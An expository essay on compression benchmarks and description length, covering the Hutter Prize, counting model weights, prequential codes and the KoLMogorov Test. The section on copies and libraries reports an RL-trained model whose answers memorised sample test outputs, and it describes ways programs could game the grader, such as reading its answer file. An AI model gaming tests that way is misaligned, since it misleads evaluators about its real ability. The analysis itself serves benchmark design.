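Two years later, Mahoney wrote a joke program called BARF that took the idea to an absurd extreme. It compresses each of the 14 files in the Calgary corpus, a standard set of test files, to a single byte and restores them correctly. The decompressor, which is about 1 MB, already contains the 14 files, so the byte only has to identify one of them. Mahoney notes that a user could easily adapt BARF to any benchmark of up to 255 files.

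BARF can also shorten every other file that isn't empty. It first tries an ordinary compression method. If that fails, it deletes the file's first byte and records the byte's value in the file name, adding ".x0a" for 0, ".x0b" for 1, and so on up to ".x9v" for 255. Each such pass makes the contents one byte shorter and the name four characters longer. Repeated passes would leave a random file of 1,000 bytes empty, with about 4,000 characters added to its name.

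Mahoney jokingly claims that the counting argument applies only to a single algorithm, whereas BARF has 257 and picks the best one for each file. But the receiver needs to know which one BARF picked, and a choice among 257 takes 8.006 bits, slightly more than the byte that BARF removed.

A version called BARFER targeted a real challenge from the programmer Mark Nelson. He had posted a million random decimal digits, packed into 415,241 bytes, and asked for a program that could print them and that, including any data it needed, was smaller than the file. BARFER moved three bytes into the file name, which left 415,238. Mahoney then added BARFER's two source files, each "compressed" by BARFER to one byte. The total was 415,240 bytes, one less than the original, but the receiver needs a working copy of BARFER to unpack its source files. Nelson (2009) reported in *The Million Random Digit Challenge*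 that people had been attempting the challenge since 2002 without success.

### Counting the decompressor

The Hutter Prize FAQ describes an even simpler trick, in which a one-gigabyte decompressor contains the whole test file and prints it from a zero-byte archive. The remedy is to add the decompressor's size to the archive's. Leonid Broukhis did this in the Calgary Compression Challenge, which ran from 1996 to 2016. Entrants had to pack everything into one archive, and a program in the archive could read only the other files there. Under these rules, BARF's total rises from 14 bytes to about a megabyte, larger than a 1997 entry of 759,881 bytes. By June 2006, Alexander Rhatushnyak had reached 589,862 bytes.

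That entry consisted of a program and a data file. Its official size was the contents of the two files plus four bytes, three for the data file's length and one to mark an ending. Craig's method would have failed under the same rule, because each cut saved one byte but each additional file would have added at least four.

Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark also adds the decompressor's size to the total. Its test file, enwik9, is a billion bytes of Wikipedia. Because the file is public, anyone who can get an entrant's program can check the result. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* therefore requires entrants to offer their programs as a free download, or at least a free trial. The benchmark also accepts programs that need more time or memory than most people have. In January 2021, for example, a neural network called NNCP beat the previous best program by more than 3%,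 but it was too slow for the Hutter Prize.

### The Hutter Prize

The prize uses the same file, enwik9, but has stricter rules. An entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, a program that prints the original when run without any input. According to the Hutter Prize rules, the score is the size of the compressor plus the size of this archive, plus the length of any command-line options the programs need. The programs may not read from the network, dictionaries or any other outside source. They may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of temporary disk space, but no graphics processor. The time limit is 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on the Geekbench 5 speed test. On one core of the organisers' Intel laptop, this comes to about 49 hours.

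The Hutter Prize counts the compressor's size, even though the receiver never needs the compressor, because Hutter wants to reward programs that find the structure in a text themselves, not people who work it out beforehand by hand or on a supercomputer. If the compressor's size didn't count, an entrant could prepare the archive in advance and submit a "compressor" that ignored its input and printed the archive. Under the actual rule, the archive would count twice. A list of common words that the compressor and decompressor both use would also count twice. Entrants may submit a separate decompressor instead of a self-extracting archive, but its size normally counts double, so a word list would count three times. Hutter advises writing a short program that builds the list from enwik9.

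The prize limits running time because, with unlimited time, a program could find very short descriptions by trying all possible programs. In theory, the prize could instead penalize time in bits, adding one bit each time the running time doubles. Hutter calculates that a program running for 30 days would then be penalized only 21 bits more than one running for a second. That is less than three bytes, so the prize has a fixed limit.

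Hutter started the prize in 2006 with a 100 MB file, and Rhatushnyak won all four awards for that file between 2006 and 2017. The prize moved to a larger file, enwik9, in 2020, and *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists four awards since then.

| Date | Entrant | Program | Total size in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak (baseline, no award) | phda9v1.8 | 116,673,681 |
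| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast cmix | 114,156,155 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 |

The last entry is still the record in 2026, at 0.886 bits per character, down from 0.93 for the older record in the prize's FAQ. Each award is roughly the percentage improvement times €500,000, so Orav and Knoll received €7,950 for an improvement of 1.59%. An improvement must be at least 1% to win, so the next winner has to get below 109,685,197 bytes. CoRecursive's *The Hutter Prize*, a podcast episode about the contest's first 20 years, mentions a language model that compressed better than every record but could not win, because its weights would count as part of the decompressor.

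### Programs tuned to one file

The rules count any enwik9 data hidden in a program toward the entry's size, but they allow a program that works on no other file. Entrants can therefore study enwik9 for years and build what they learn into their programs.

An early entry achieved a smaller total size with a much larger decompressor. The 2006 baseline for the 100 MB file had a decompressor of 35,328 bytes. Rhatushnyak's first entry that August had one of 244,224 bytes, almost 209,000 more, but its archive was about 692,000 bytes smaller, so the total fell by about 483,000 bytes. Much of the increase was probably a word list, since the FAQ describes a program from the same family, PAQ8H, as containing 800 KB of tokens. Even if the additional bytes had counted twice, as they would under the present rules, the entry's total would have been smaller than the baseline's. The size of a decompressor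 alone doesn't reveal such tuning, because an entrant can put a word list in the archive instead.

Entrants have also rearranged the file. Margaritov's starlit places similar Wikipedia articles next to each other, so that the compressor can use one article to predict the next. For a file of 200,000 articles, listing an arbitrary new order takes log2(200,000!) bits, or about 404,000 bytes, so storing the list only helps if the new order saves more than that. If the articles carry numbers that increase through the original file, the decompressor can restore the original order by sorting and doesn't need the list. Only the compressor then has to contain the new order, and a contest that ignored the compressor's size would not count those bytes.

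Hutter argues that counting the program's length limits the benefit of such tuning. Someone could write thousands of rules of grammar and meaning into a compressor, but each rule would add bytes. Hutter expects most progress to come from programs that learn the rules from the text, which should compress other texts well too. Hutter also thinks the file holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, so even a program tuned to it is tuned to human knowledge.

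The defence works against smuggling. A table can improve the score only by saving more bytes than it takes up, so it must describe something real about the file. But it may describe a pattern peculiar to that file. Suppose an entrant tries 1,024 settings of a program on enwik9 and keeps the best. Writing that setting into the program takes 10 bits and might save thousands of bytes. The total is then a correct description length for enwik9, but it doesn't show whether the setting would save anything on another text.

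The essay *hutter prize* objects more broadly that the contest is "impeccable in theory, but marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws". These laws describe how language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing power, all of which the prize restricts. The essay proposes instead to test programs on text written after they were submitted, and to let each entrant build on the current champion's predictions. An entrant's score would be the number of bits it saved compared with the champion.

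Other contests already use data that entrants haven't seen. Under its *Rules and Conditions*, the Global Data Compression Competition gave developers only 40% of each test set. Mahoney's *Generic Compression Benchmark* uses a million strings, each the output of a small random program, and testers can generate a new set at any time. Tuning a program to one set therefore doesn't help it on the next, although the strings are very different from human writing.

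Hutter objects that a secret test set may leak, and that much of the text on the internet exists in several copies, so a huge network trained on the web may have the test text in its training data anyway. Counting the program's size avoids both problems without secrecy. Using text written after the entry deadline largely avoids them too, and also tests whether a method works on more than one file. The two safeguards can be combined. If the programs accept files other than enwik9, one could run the 2019 baseline and the four later winners on another gigabyte of Wikipedia and see how much of the winners' 5% improvement remained.

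## The cost of the model itself

The Hutter Prize includes the decompressor in the compressed size. Researchers who test language models usually leave out the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, although these often take up more space than the test data. If the weights are not counted, a large enough model can store the test data in them and reach a compressed size close to zero.

### A model that stores the test data

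Suppose a model is a table of 1,024 test files of 8 million bits each. If the receiver already has the table, the sender only has to name a file, as with Mahoney's BARF, and here that takes 10 bits. Once the file is named, the table gives every correct bit a probability of 1, so the file's log-loss is zero. If the sender also has to transmit the table, that takes 8 million bits for each file in it, and nothing is saved. DeMoss and colleagues use a lookup table to illustrate the rule that a model is good only if it shortens the data by more bits than it takes to specify the model.

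Neural networks can store data in the same way. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) discusses image classifiers that learn randomly assigned labels perfectly. Their log-loss on those labels is almost zero, although there was no pattern to learn. By the counting argument, a code that includes the model can almost never shorten random labels by more than a few bits. In their own experiment with random labels, Blier and Ollivier added the information in the weights to the training loss. The network then memorised nothing, and the labels took as many bits to encode as they would without a model.

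A penalty for model size has to count the bits in the weights, not just the number of weights. Abudy and colleagues point out that a single weight with enough digits could hold an entire body of text.

### Raw and adjusted compression rates

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports compression rates both with and without counting the model's weights in the compressed size. The tests used Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, both long superseded, on three datasets of one gigabyte each. The text was enwik9, the Wikipedia file used for the Hutter Prize. The images were 32-by-64-pixel greyscale patches of photographs, and the audio was recorded English speech. Chinchilla was trained on text, and Delétang and colleagues thought it unlikely that its training data contained images or audio encoded as text.

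The raw rate is the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The adjusted rate adds the weights, at two bytes each, to the compressed size.

| Compressor | Text, raw | Text, adjusted | Images, raw | Images, adjusted | Speech, raw | Speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0% | 23.0% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% | 215.8% | 216.5% | 228.2% | 228.9% |
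| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3% | 211.3% | 62.2% | 262.2% | 24.9% | 224.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 14,008% | 48.0% | 14,048% | 21.0% | 14,021% |

The largest Chinchilla model's raw compression rates beat those of PNG, an image format, which reached 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, which reached 30.3%. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla rates of 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which are lower than those in its results table. With either set of figures, the advantage disappears once the weights are counted, because 70 billion weights take up 140 GB, 140 times the size of each dataset. Stored at 4 bits each, they would still take up 35 GB.

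The size of the weights matters less when there is more data to compress. Compared with LZMA2, the largest Chinchilla saves 147 MB per gigabyte of text. If that rate held for more text of the same kind, the model would make up for its weights after about 950 GB. The 7-billion version has a raw rate of 10.2% on text, so moving from 7 to 70 billion weights saves only another 19 MB per gigabyte. It would take about 6.6 TB of text to make up for the additional 126 GB. The best model size therefore depends on the amount of data. When Delétang and colleagues tested small transformers, the adjusted rate for each amount of text improved with model size up to a point and then got worse.

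One of those small transformers did save more space than its weights took up. Trained on the first tenth of enwik9, it compressed the whole file to 17.7% of its original size, weights included. On images and speech, it more than doubled the size of the data.

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for the best model size in this range. They trained transformers on 165 GB of text, images, audio or a mixture, then compressed a gigabyte from a source absent from the training data. The weights took up between 0.8 and 40.3 MB. Counting the weights, the best models compressed Reddit posts to 21.7% of their original size, against 28.6% for LZMA2, and speech to 48.7%, against 53.8% for FLAC. They compressed photographs of faces to 28.5%, which was better than PNG's 42.6% but worse than the 26.0% of JPEG-XL, a newer image format. The paper's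 abstract nevertheless lists JPEG-XL among the compressors the models can beat. Compressing the gigabyte of text took more than five days, compared with 15 minutes for LZMA2.

None of these small models did well on a kind of data missing from its training. Chinchilla could compress images after training on text, but no model small enough to save more than its own size on a gigabyte of data has shown a similar ability. That ability may require a large model, in which case an adjusted rate on a dataset this small can't show it.

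### Sending the weights

Adding the weights to the compressed data, as the adjusted rates do, gives a two-part code. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values, shortens the model but usually makes its predictions worse, so the data take more bits. An ordinary compressor helps little; Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that it shortened the weights of their trained models by at most 11%.

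Blier and Ollivier compared codes for the labels of two standard image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs), assuming the receiver already has the images.

| Code | MNIST labels, in thousands of bits | CIFAR-10 labels, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, specially compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
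| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The two-part figures are minimums because they include only the weights. With the practical compression methods of the time, sending the weights took at least twice as many bits as sending the MNIST labels without a model. A more experimental scheme let training adjust only 290 numbers, which determined all the weights. Sending those numbers took about 9,300 bits, but the network classified only 90% of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.4% for the networks in the two-part rows.

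A variational code avoids choosing one precision for every weight. The sender describes each weight by a range of plausible values, wide if the exact value hardly matters and narrow if it does. The cost is

KL(β‖α) + the average code length of the data with weights drawn from β

where α is a distribution over weights that both sides agreed on beforehand and β is the one the sender settles on after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β has moved from α. A weight that stays where α put it costs nothing. The choice of α seems arbitrary, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes. That paper proves that some codes of this kind for transformers are optimal in the limit, which does not settle how many bits a given finite network should cost.

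Two networks with the same number of weights can also hold different amounts of information. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compared a geometric measure of complexity with compressibility in language models of up to 6.9 billion weights. The more complex models were generally harder to compress, and the relation was especially close for quantisation. Counting 16 bits for every weight ignores this difference, so the total is best read as an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe a model.

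### Training the model again at the other end

A prequential code doesn't need to include the model's weights in the message, because the receiver trains the same model on the items already sent. However, the model's poor predictions early on make the message longer. NNCP, the slow neural network that led Mahoney's benchmark, works this way. In Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' tests, it compressed the gigabyte of Reddit posts to 204 MB, although its 187 million weights would take up 374 MB at two bytes each.

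The early losses can be large. With one network on CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier found that each label took fewer bits to encode than it would without a model after about 1,000 images, but the running total didn't fall below the no-model total until about 5,000. They shortened the code further by switching between models along the way, which reduced the extra bits caused by a large network's poor early predictions.

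In February 2023 Jack Rae, then at OpenAI, applied the same reasoning to large language models in a talk called "Compression for AGI". According to the abstract in Fu (2023), *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, models with hundreds of billions of parameters "are actually state-of-the-art lossless compressors". At two bytes each, 280 billion weights take up 560 GB, so the claim depends on not having to send the weights along with the compressed data.

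In an invented example, a model with 280 billion weights trains once through 4 terabytes of text. Its loss averages 0.7 bits per byte over the run and ends at 0.6. Sending the finished model and then the text would take 860 GB, with 560 GB for the weights and 300 GB for the encoded text. Sending a training program of a few megabytes and encoding each batch before the model learns from it would take about 350 GB. Doubling the number of weights would not directly lengthen this second message.

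The argument is sound for the training text, which those 350 GB encode, but the model's size still counts when it compresses other data. Someone who wants to use this model to send a gigabyte of new images must first give the receiver either the weights or the 350 GB message needed to retrain them.

A sum of training losses also omits several smaller items. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) states that the prequential code assumes the sender and receiver both know the learning algorithm, including the architecture, optimiser and weight initialisation. The program that specifies these is negligible for terabytes of text but not for MNIST. A 10-kilobyte training script is 80,000 bits, almost 20 times the 4,100 bits for the labels, though the two together are still less than half of the 199,000 bits the labels need without a model.

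Blier and Ollivier say that hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, take few bits to send. They are right, since naming one of 1,000 combinations takes 10 bits. But they reported the network and settings with the shortest code, so strictly they should add those bits. Random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and other random choices, work the same way. A seed fixed in advance adds no bits, and one picked from 1,024 after seeing the results adds 10. Picking the best seed is unlikely to save much more than that by luck. By the counting argument, the chance that the best of 1,024 seeds saves 20 bits or more on random data is below one in a thousand.

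The order of the data can hide far more information. Suppose Alice sorts the 60,000 MNIST images by digit before giving them to Bob. She can then send him all the labels by listing where each new digit begins, which takes nine 16-bit numbers, or 144 bits. The rest of the label information is in the order of the images, which can carry up to about 866,000 bits. Alice and Bob therefore have to fix the order without using the labels, for example by shuffling with an agreed seed.

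### Limiting the size

A contest can also limit model size and ignore differences below the limit, as Parameter Golf did with its limit of 16 MB. This is easy to enforce, and the organisers don't have to choose a precision. If every entrant uses the full limit, adding model size to the scores wouldn't change their order.

However, the 16 MB allowance was large compared with the compressed test data. At the best valid score of about 1.058 bits per byte, the 151 million bytes of test text compress to 20 MB. Adding 16 MB for the model would raise the score to about 1.9. An entrant could have stored much of the compressed test text within the limit, so the contest needed separate rules against training on the test set.

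The three ways of accounting for the model can give it quite different scores. Suppose 1,000 binary digits tend to alternate, so that 450 of the 500 digits that follow a 0 are 1s, and 450 of the 500 that follow a 1 are 0s. The model has two parameters, the probabilities of a change after a 0 and after a 1. The receiver knows the model's form beforehand but not these probabilities. With both set to exactly 0.9, encoding the digits takes 469.0 bits.

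| Way of charging | Bits in the model | Bits for the digits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, 1 bit per probability | 2 | 573.5 | 575.5 |
| Two-part, 4 bits per probability | 8 | 469.3 | 477.3 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per probability | 64 | 469.0 | 533.0 |
| Prequential, with Laplace's rule | 0 | 478.8 | 478.8 |
| Limit of 64 bits, two 32-bit probabilities | 64, not counted | 469.0 | 469.0 |
| Limit of 64 bits, two 4-bit probabilities and part of the message | 64, not counted | 413.3 | 413.3 |

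With one bit per probability, the sender can only choose between 0.25 and 0.75, and encoding the digits takes more than 100 extra bits. Four bits allow 0.906, which is close enough that any further precision adds more bits than it saves. The prequential code, which applies Laplace's rule separately after 0s and after 1s, comes within two bits of the best two-part code.

The last row shows how someone can exploit a limit. The two probabilities need only 8 of the 64 bits, so the sender moves the first 56 bits of the compressed message into the unused space. The score falls by 56 bits, although the predictions are the same and the true total is still 477.3 bits. With a limit of 478 bits, the whole message would fit and the score would be zero.

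### Training with a charge on the weights

Training can exploit an unused size allowance without anyone intending it. When Abudy and colleagues didn't penalize a network's size, they limited it to about three times the size of the perfect starting network. In a task using a small artificial fragment of English, the starting network took 870 bits, and the search without a size penalty produced one of 2,625 bits, at the limit. This network predicted the training sentences better than the true grammar would, but its test score was 39% worse than the best possible.

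The usual remedies penalise large weights, by their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). On this task, their test scores were 13% and 21% worse than the best possible, respectively. A small weight can still contain a lot of information, so Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and penalise the number of digits. The penalty is larger for 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000, than for 0.1, which is a larger number but can be written as 1/10. With this penalty, the search found a 414-bit network whose test score was 2% worse than the best possible.

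The penalty on model size had removed slightly too much from even that network, which gave zero probability to something that occurred in the test. Its score would have been infinite without Abudy and colleagues' correction. The penalty also changes in jumps as the digits of a fraction change, which rules out gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all large networks, because it needs a smooth slope to follow. The evidence so far comes from tiny networks and a genetic search that began at a correct solution.

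*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) uses a smooth objective instead. Its system, CompressARC, solves puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the last pair lacks its output grid. CompressARC trains a randomly initialised network of 76,000 weights on that one puzzle for about 20 minutes. The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into probabilities for the colour of every cell. The training objective is the number of bits needed to specify z, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, plus the number needed to correct the known cells. The objective counts no bits for correcting the missing grid, so the network can fill it with whatever follows from a short description of the rest.

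In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. Training left information in only four of the 18 parts of z. That information included the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

CompressARC solved 20% of the benchmark's public evaluation puzzles. A standard image network that, like CompressARC, trained only on the puzzle at hand solved 0.75%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists CompressARC as third in that year's paper award. Systems with far more training data had done much better, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in 2024 on a different set of puzzles.

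Liao and Gu write of carefully counting the bits in the weights, and their program includes a separate set of weights for each puzzle. But the loss they state contains only the two terms above, so it is not a full description length. At 16 bits each, 76,000 weights come to 1.2 million bits, while a 30-by-30 grid in ten colours takes at most 3,000. The network's design probably prevents it from simply storing the puzzle. The network treats all colours and directions alike, so any information that distinguishes them has to pass through z, where its bits are counted. Liao and Gu used the benchmark's training puzzles to help design the network.

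The 20% result still holds, because it counts correct answers to grids the network had never seen. It shows that a carefully designed network can find rules from very few examples when it is penalized for the information in z. Whether penalizing the information in the weights as well would help remains untested.

### Charging for computation

Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, charge language models for computing instead of storage. Their measure is

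(bits saved per token + b) / log2(arithmetic operations per token)

The bits saved are the token's original size minus its code length. Yuan and colleagues chose a negative constant b, for example -24 for their mixed text, so that models of different sizes from the same series would get nearly the same value. The similarity within a series therefore comes partly from this choice, though the fact that one constant works for several series is informative. Yuan and colleagues scored 56 models on five collections of text and code. A developer can use the measure to compare model families or predict how a larger version will perform.

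A model can score well on this measure by storing the test data. The score is the number of bits saved per token, minus 24, divided by the base-2 logarithm of the operations used per token. If an average token takes 36 bits uncompressed, and a model encodes it in 2.7 bits using 14 billion operations, the model scores (33.3 - 24) / 33.7, or 0.28. A lookup table of the test text saves all 36 bits and might need 1,000 operations per token, which gives 12 / 10, or 1.2. In models made of many specialised parts, called experts, the measure also counts only the parts that are active for a token, so inactive weights don't lower the score. This is reasonable for judging how much computation a model needs to run. The score can show how well a model predicts unfamiliar text only if the test uses data the model hasn't stored.

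### Text newer than the model

Many researchers would reply that a pretrained model is fair background knowledge if the test text is newer than the model. Similarly, the size of a zip file doesn't include the zip program on the receiver's computer. Weights fixed before a text existed can't contain a lookup table made from it. Grünwald's counting argument also applies, because the code was fixed before anyone saw the data.

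Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's size has to count toward the compressed size, because the receiver can't decode the message without the weights. That is correct unless the receiver already has the model. In that case the receiver can decode the message without being sent the weights, and may use them for thousands of other messages. *Meet LLMc* (2025), from the University of Washington, describes a working compressor based on a language model. The compressor needs special software to keep its calculations numerically stable, and it encodes each token's rank among the model's predictions instead of using the probabilities directly.

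Whether the weights should count depends on what the score is for. It is fair to leave them out when testing which of two existing models predicts new text better. Chinchilla's raw compression rate on images is informative for a similar reason. The photographs were older than the model, but its weights couldn't have stored them if its training data contained none of them. The weights should count when the claim is that a model has found a short explanation of its data, because 140 GB of weights may contain many separate facts and few general rules.

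Newly written text can contain old material, such as quotations, licences and reposted articles, which a large model may have memorised. If 5% of a test text is copied from one model's training data but not another's, the first model can compress the text up to about 5% smaller without predicting the rest any better. Testers can reduce this advantage by removing passages that appear in older text. They also need to test all the models on the same text, written after the newest model finished training, and find fresh text whenever they add a newer model.

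The defence doesn't apply when a model is trained to minimise the code length of the data it is learning. The weights then change in response to the data they encode, so the code length has to include the bits needed to describe the weights, unless each item is scored before the model learns from it.

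## Writing the shortest program that prints the data

The number of bits in a neural network's weights depends on how they are stored. A computer program's size is easier to measure because its text has a definite length, and a receiver who has the programming language needs nothing else to rebuild the data. Researchers have therefore asked language models to compress data by writing programs. This is a direct attempt to find the data's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Programs can also express patterns that file compressors miss. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the example of the binary numbers written in order (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A short loop prints them, but the classic compression method LZ78 doesn't shrink them even in the long run.

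### The KoLMogorov Test

Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Kolmogorov Test*, turned the idea into a benchmark. A model is given a sequence of numbers, each representing one byte, and must write the shortest Python program that outputs exactly that sequence. One example has 74 numbers, or 592 bits. It starts with 22 numbers that follow no pattern, continues with three rising runs and ends by repeating seven earlier numbers. Gzip, an ordinary file compressor, made it longer. A language model with an arithmetic coder needed 416 bits, and a program in a small language designed for the test needed 320. The program used 181 of those bits for the 22 patternless numbers, but only 24 for a run of the same length that rises from 110 to 173 in steps of three.

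The test uses six kinds of data, about a megabyte of each: recorded speech in three formats, Wikipedia text from enwik9, human DNA, and synthetic sequences produced by random programs in the small language. Two of the speech formats store the sound wave, at 16 or 8 bits per sample, and the third, MFCC, stores only the main features of the sound. The models were given the real data in 128-byte pieces. The synthetic sequences averaged 76 bytes.

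Yoran and colleagues compressed each Python program with gzip and compared its compressed size with that of the data. In the table, a length above 1 means that the correct programs, once gzipped, were on average longer than the gzipped data.

| Data | Llama 3.1 405B: correct | Length | GPT-4o: correct | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6% | 1.66 | 69.5% | 1.34 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0% | 1.66 | 36.4% | 1.43 |
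| Speech, MFCC | 29.6% | 1.58 | 83.8% | 1.33 |
| DNA | 24.8% | 2.06 | 50.3% | 1.73 |
| Text | 6.5% | 3.17 | 54.2% | 1.94 |
| Synthetic | 33.3% | 2.18 | 44.7% | 1.65 |

Neither model beat gzip on any kind of data. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of the correct programs for real data and found that over 95% repeated the input instead of finding a pattern in it, often by cutting the list into pieces and joining them again. GPT-4o's 83.8% on MFCC data therefore mostly reflects careful copying. On synthetic data, only 20% of the correct programs were copies. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o.

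Yoran and colleagues also trained two small models, called SeqCoder, on a million synthetic sequences paired with programs that print them. The larger one, with 8 billion weights, wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new synthetic sequences. It compressed the synthetic data to 38% of its size, against 59% for gzip and 45% for a language model with an arithmetic coder, not counting that model's weights. On real data, at most 0.1% of its programs were correct. The synthetic data came from programs in the same language SeqCoder wrote in, so every sequence was certain to have a program in that language that printed it. Nobody knows whether a short program in any practical language can print a typical 128-byte piece of speech.

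The test's leaderboard page, *The KoLMogorov-Test*, lists only Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and SeqCoder, all long superseded, so its scores don't show how hard the task is for the models of 2026. GPT-4o and Llama had to write their programs without running them, whereas an agent that can run its code would notice a miscopied list at once. Current models can infer rules from examples. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) showed models the behaviour of hidden short programs, and the best of 105 model set-ups predicted 92% of the answers correctly. But predicting what a program will do is a different task from writing one shorter than a gzip file.

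### Copies, libraries and files

Yoran and colleagues write that their metric "cannot be gamed". They are right that a program can't get credit for the wrong output, because the grader runs it and compares every byte. They also claim that a short program must capture a pattern in the data, but that depends on what the program can use without adding to its measured length.

In the KoLMogorov Test, a program that prints the data literally is a correct answer because there are no hidden cases, and its length is a fair penalty for finding no pattern. In ordinary programming tests, the same approach would be a loophole. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 56 of 700 answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning contained memorised sample inputs and outputs, and four more were constant or degenerate guesses. All but one of these 60 answers failed every hidden test.

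However, the formula for the compression rate would let a model improve its rate by answering with nonsense instead of a long, correct program. The formula replaces a wrong program with the raw data plus one bit, which gives a 128-byte piece a rate of 1.001, but it counts a correct program at full length even if that is longer than the raw data. Gzip made pieces of 16-bit speech about 15% larger than the raw data, and GPT-4o's correct programs were a third longer than gzip's output, so their rates would be about 1.5. Using the raw data whenever the program is longer would fix this, and the receiver can already tell from the extra bit which one was sent.

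A program can exploit a library that already contains the answer. The Python program "import this" has 11 characters and prints a list of maxims, more than 800 characters long, that is stored in the standard library. The test doesn't count that library, though it bars programs from importing arbitrary modules. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) defines conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x|y), as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If y is a library that the test doesn't count, the score is an upper bound on K(x|y), which can be far below K(x). If y contains the answer, the program only has to name it, as with the files stored in Mahoney's BARF. Legitimate retrieval also takes bits, almost 20 to name one sequence in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, according to Hernández-Orallo (2026) in *Artificiality's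 First Exam*.

Anything a program can reach through a file name or web address becomes part of y. The test text comes from a public file, so a program of perhaps 100 bytes could download that file and extract a one-megabyte passage, for a compression rate of 0.0001. A program could also open the file of expected answers on the grader's own disk. The official rules block internet access, and a grader should also run each program where it can read only the submitted files.

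The same rules let entrants add a decoder with their own helper functions. In the page's toy example, a compressed program of 64 bytes prints eight numbers with the help of a 118-byte decoder. The rate is 8.0 if the decoder isn't counted and 22.75 if it is. The evaluation returns both figures, but the organisers treat a decoder as negligible if it is under 100 KB and doesn't grow with the data. On a one-megabyte dataset, that allowance is 10% of the data. An entrant who hid 100 KB of the gzipped text in the decoder would lower gzip's rate from 0.357 to 0.257 without finding any more patterns in the data. The organisers require the decoder to be counted only for the one-gigabyte datasets, where the same 100 KB would change the rate by 0.0001.

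### The choice of language

Program length also depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every sequence x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter for B, written in A, that is c bits long. Placing the interpreter in front of any B program gives an A program with the same output, so the shortest A program that prints x is at most c bits longer than the shortest B program that does. The interpreter is the same for every x, so c doesn't depend on the data. An interpreter for A written in B gives the same bound in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

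The theorem doesn't guarantee that c is small. The leaderboard page suggests writing programs as lambda expressions, a very simple notation whose interpreter can fit in 383 bytes. Even that is 3,064 bits, about three times the size of a 128-byte piece of data. A program that prints such a piece literally takes little more than 1,024 bits, so with a constant this large, the pieces that are simple in one language could be completely different from those that are simple in another.

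A small change to a programming language can reverse which of two sequences has the shorter program. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses a language that assigns a fixed number of bits to each kind of rule. Printing 1 forever takes 3.58 bits, and repeating 01 takes 6.17. If the language were changed so that the single bit 0 meant "repeat 01" and a 1 meant that a program in the original language followed, repeating 01 would take 1 bit and printing 1 forever would take 4.58, so the alternating sequence would be the simpler one.

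The constant can also decide which of two models wins. Suppose model A finds a rule that leaves 3 bits of corrections per byte, and model B finds a worse rule that leaves 4. Language P has a built-in function for model A's rule, so the rule takes 100 bits to write in P but 400 in language S. Language S has one for model B's rule, which takes 100 bits in S but 400 in P.

| Data | Model A in P | Model B in P | Model A in S | Model B in S |
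|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bytes | 484 bits | 912 bits | 784 bits | 612 bits |
| 1,000 bytes | 3,100 bits | 4,400 bits | 3,400 bits | 4,100 bits |

The winner on 128 bytes depends on the language, but model A wins in both languages on anything longer than 300 bytes, because its savings grow with the data while the function's definition stays the same length. Testing on thousands of short pieces doesn't remove the dependence on language if each program has to define the function again. Over the 7,800 pieces in a megabyte, the additional 300 bits per piece would come to about 290 KB, more than a quarter of the data. The leaderboard page recommends submitting one program for the whole sequence, which avoids repeating the definition, but the published scores come from short pieces.

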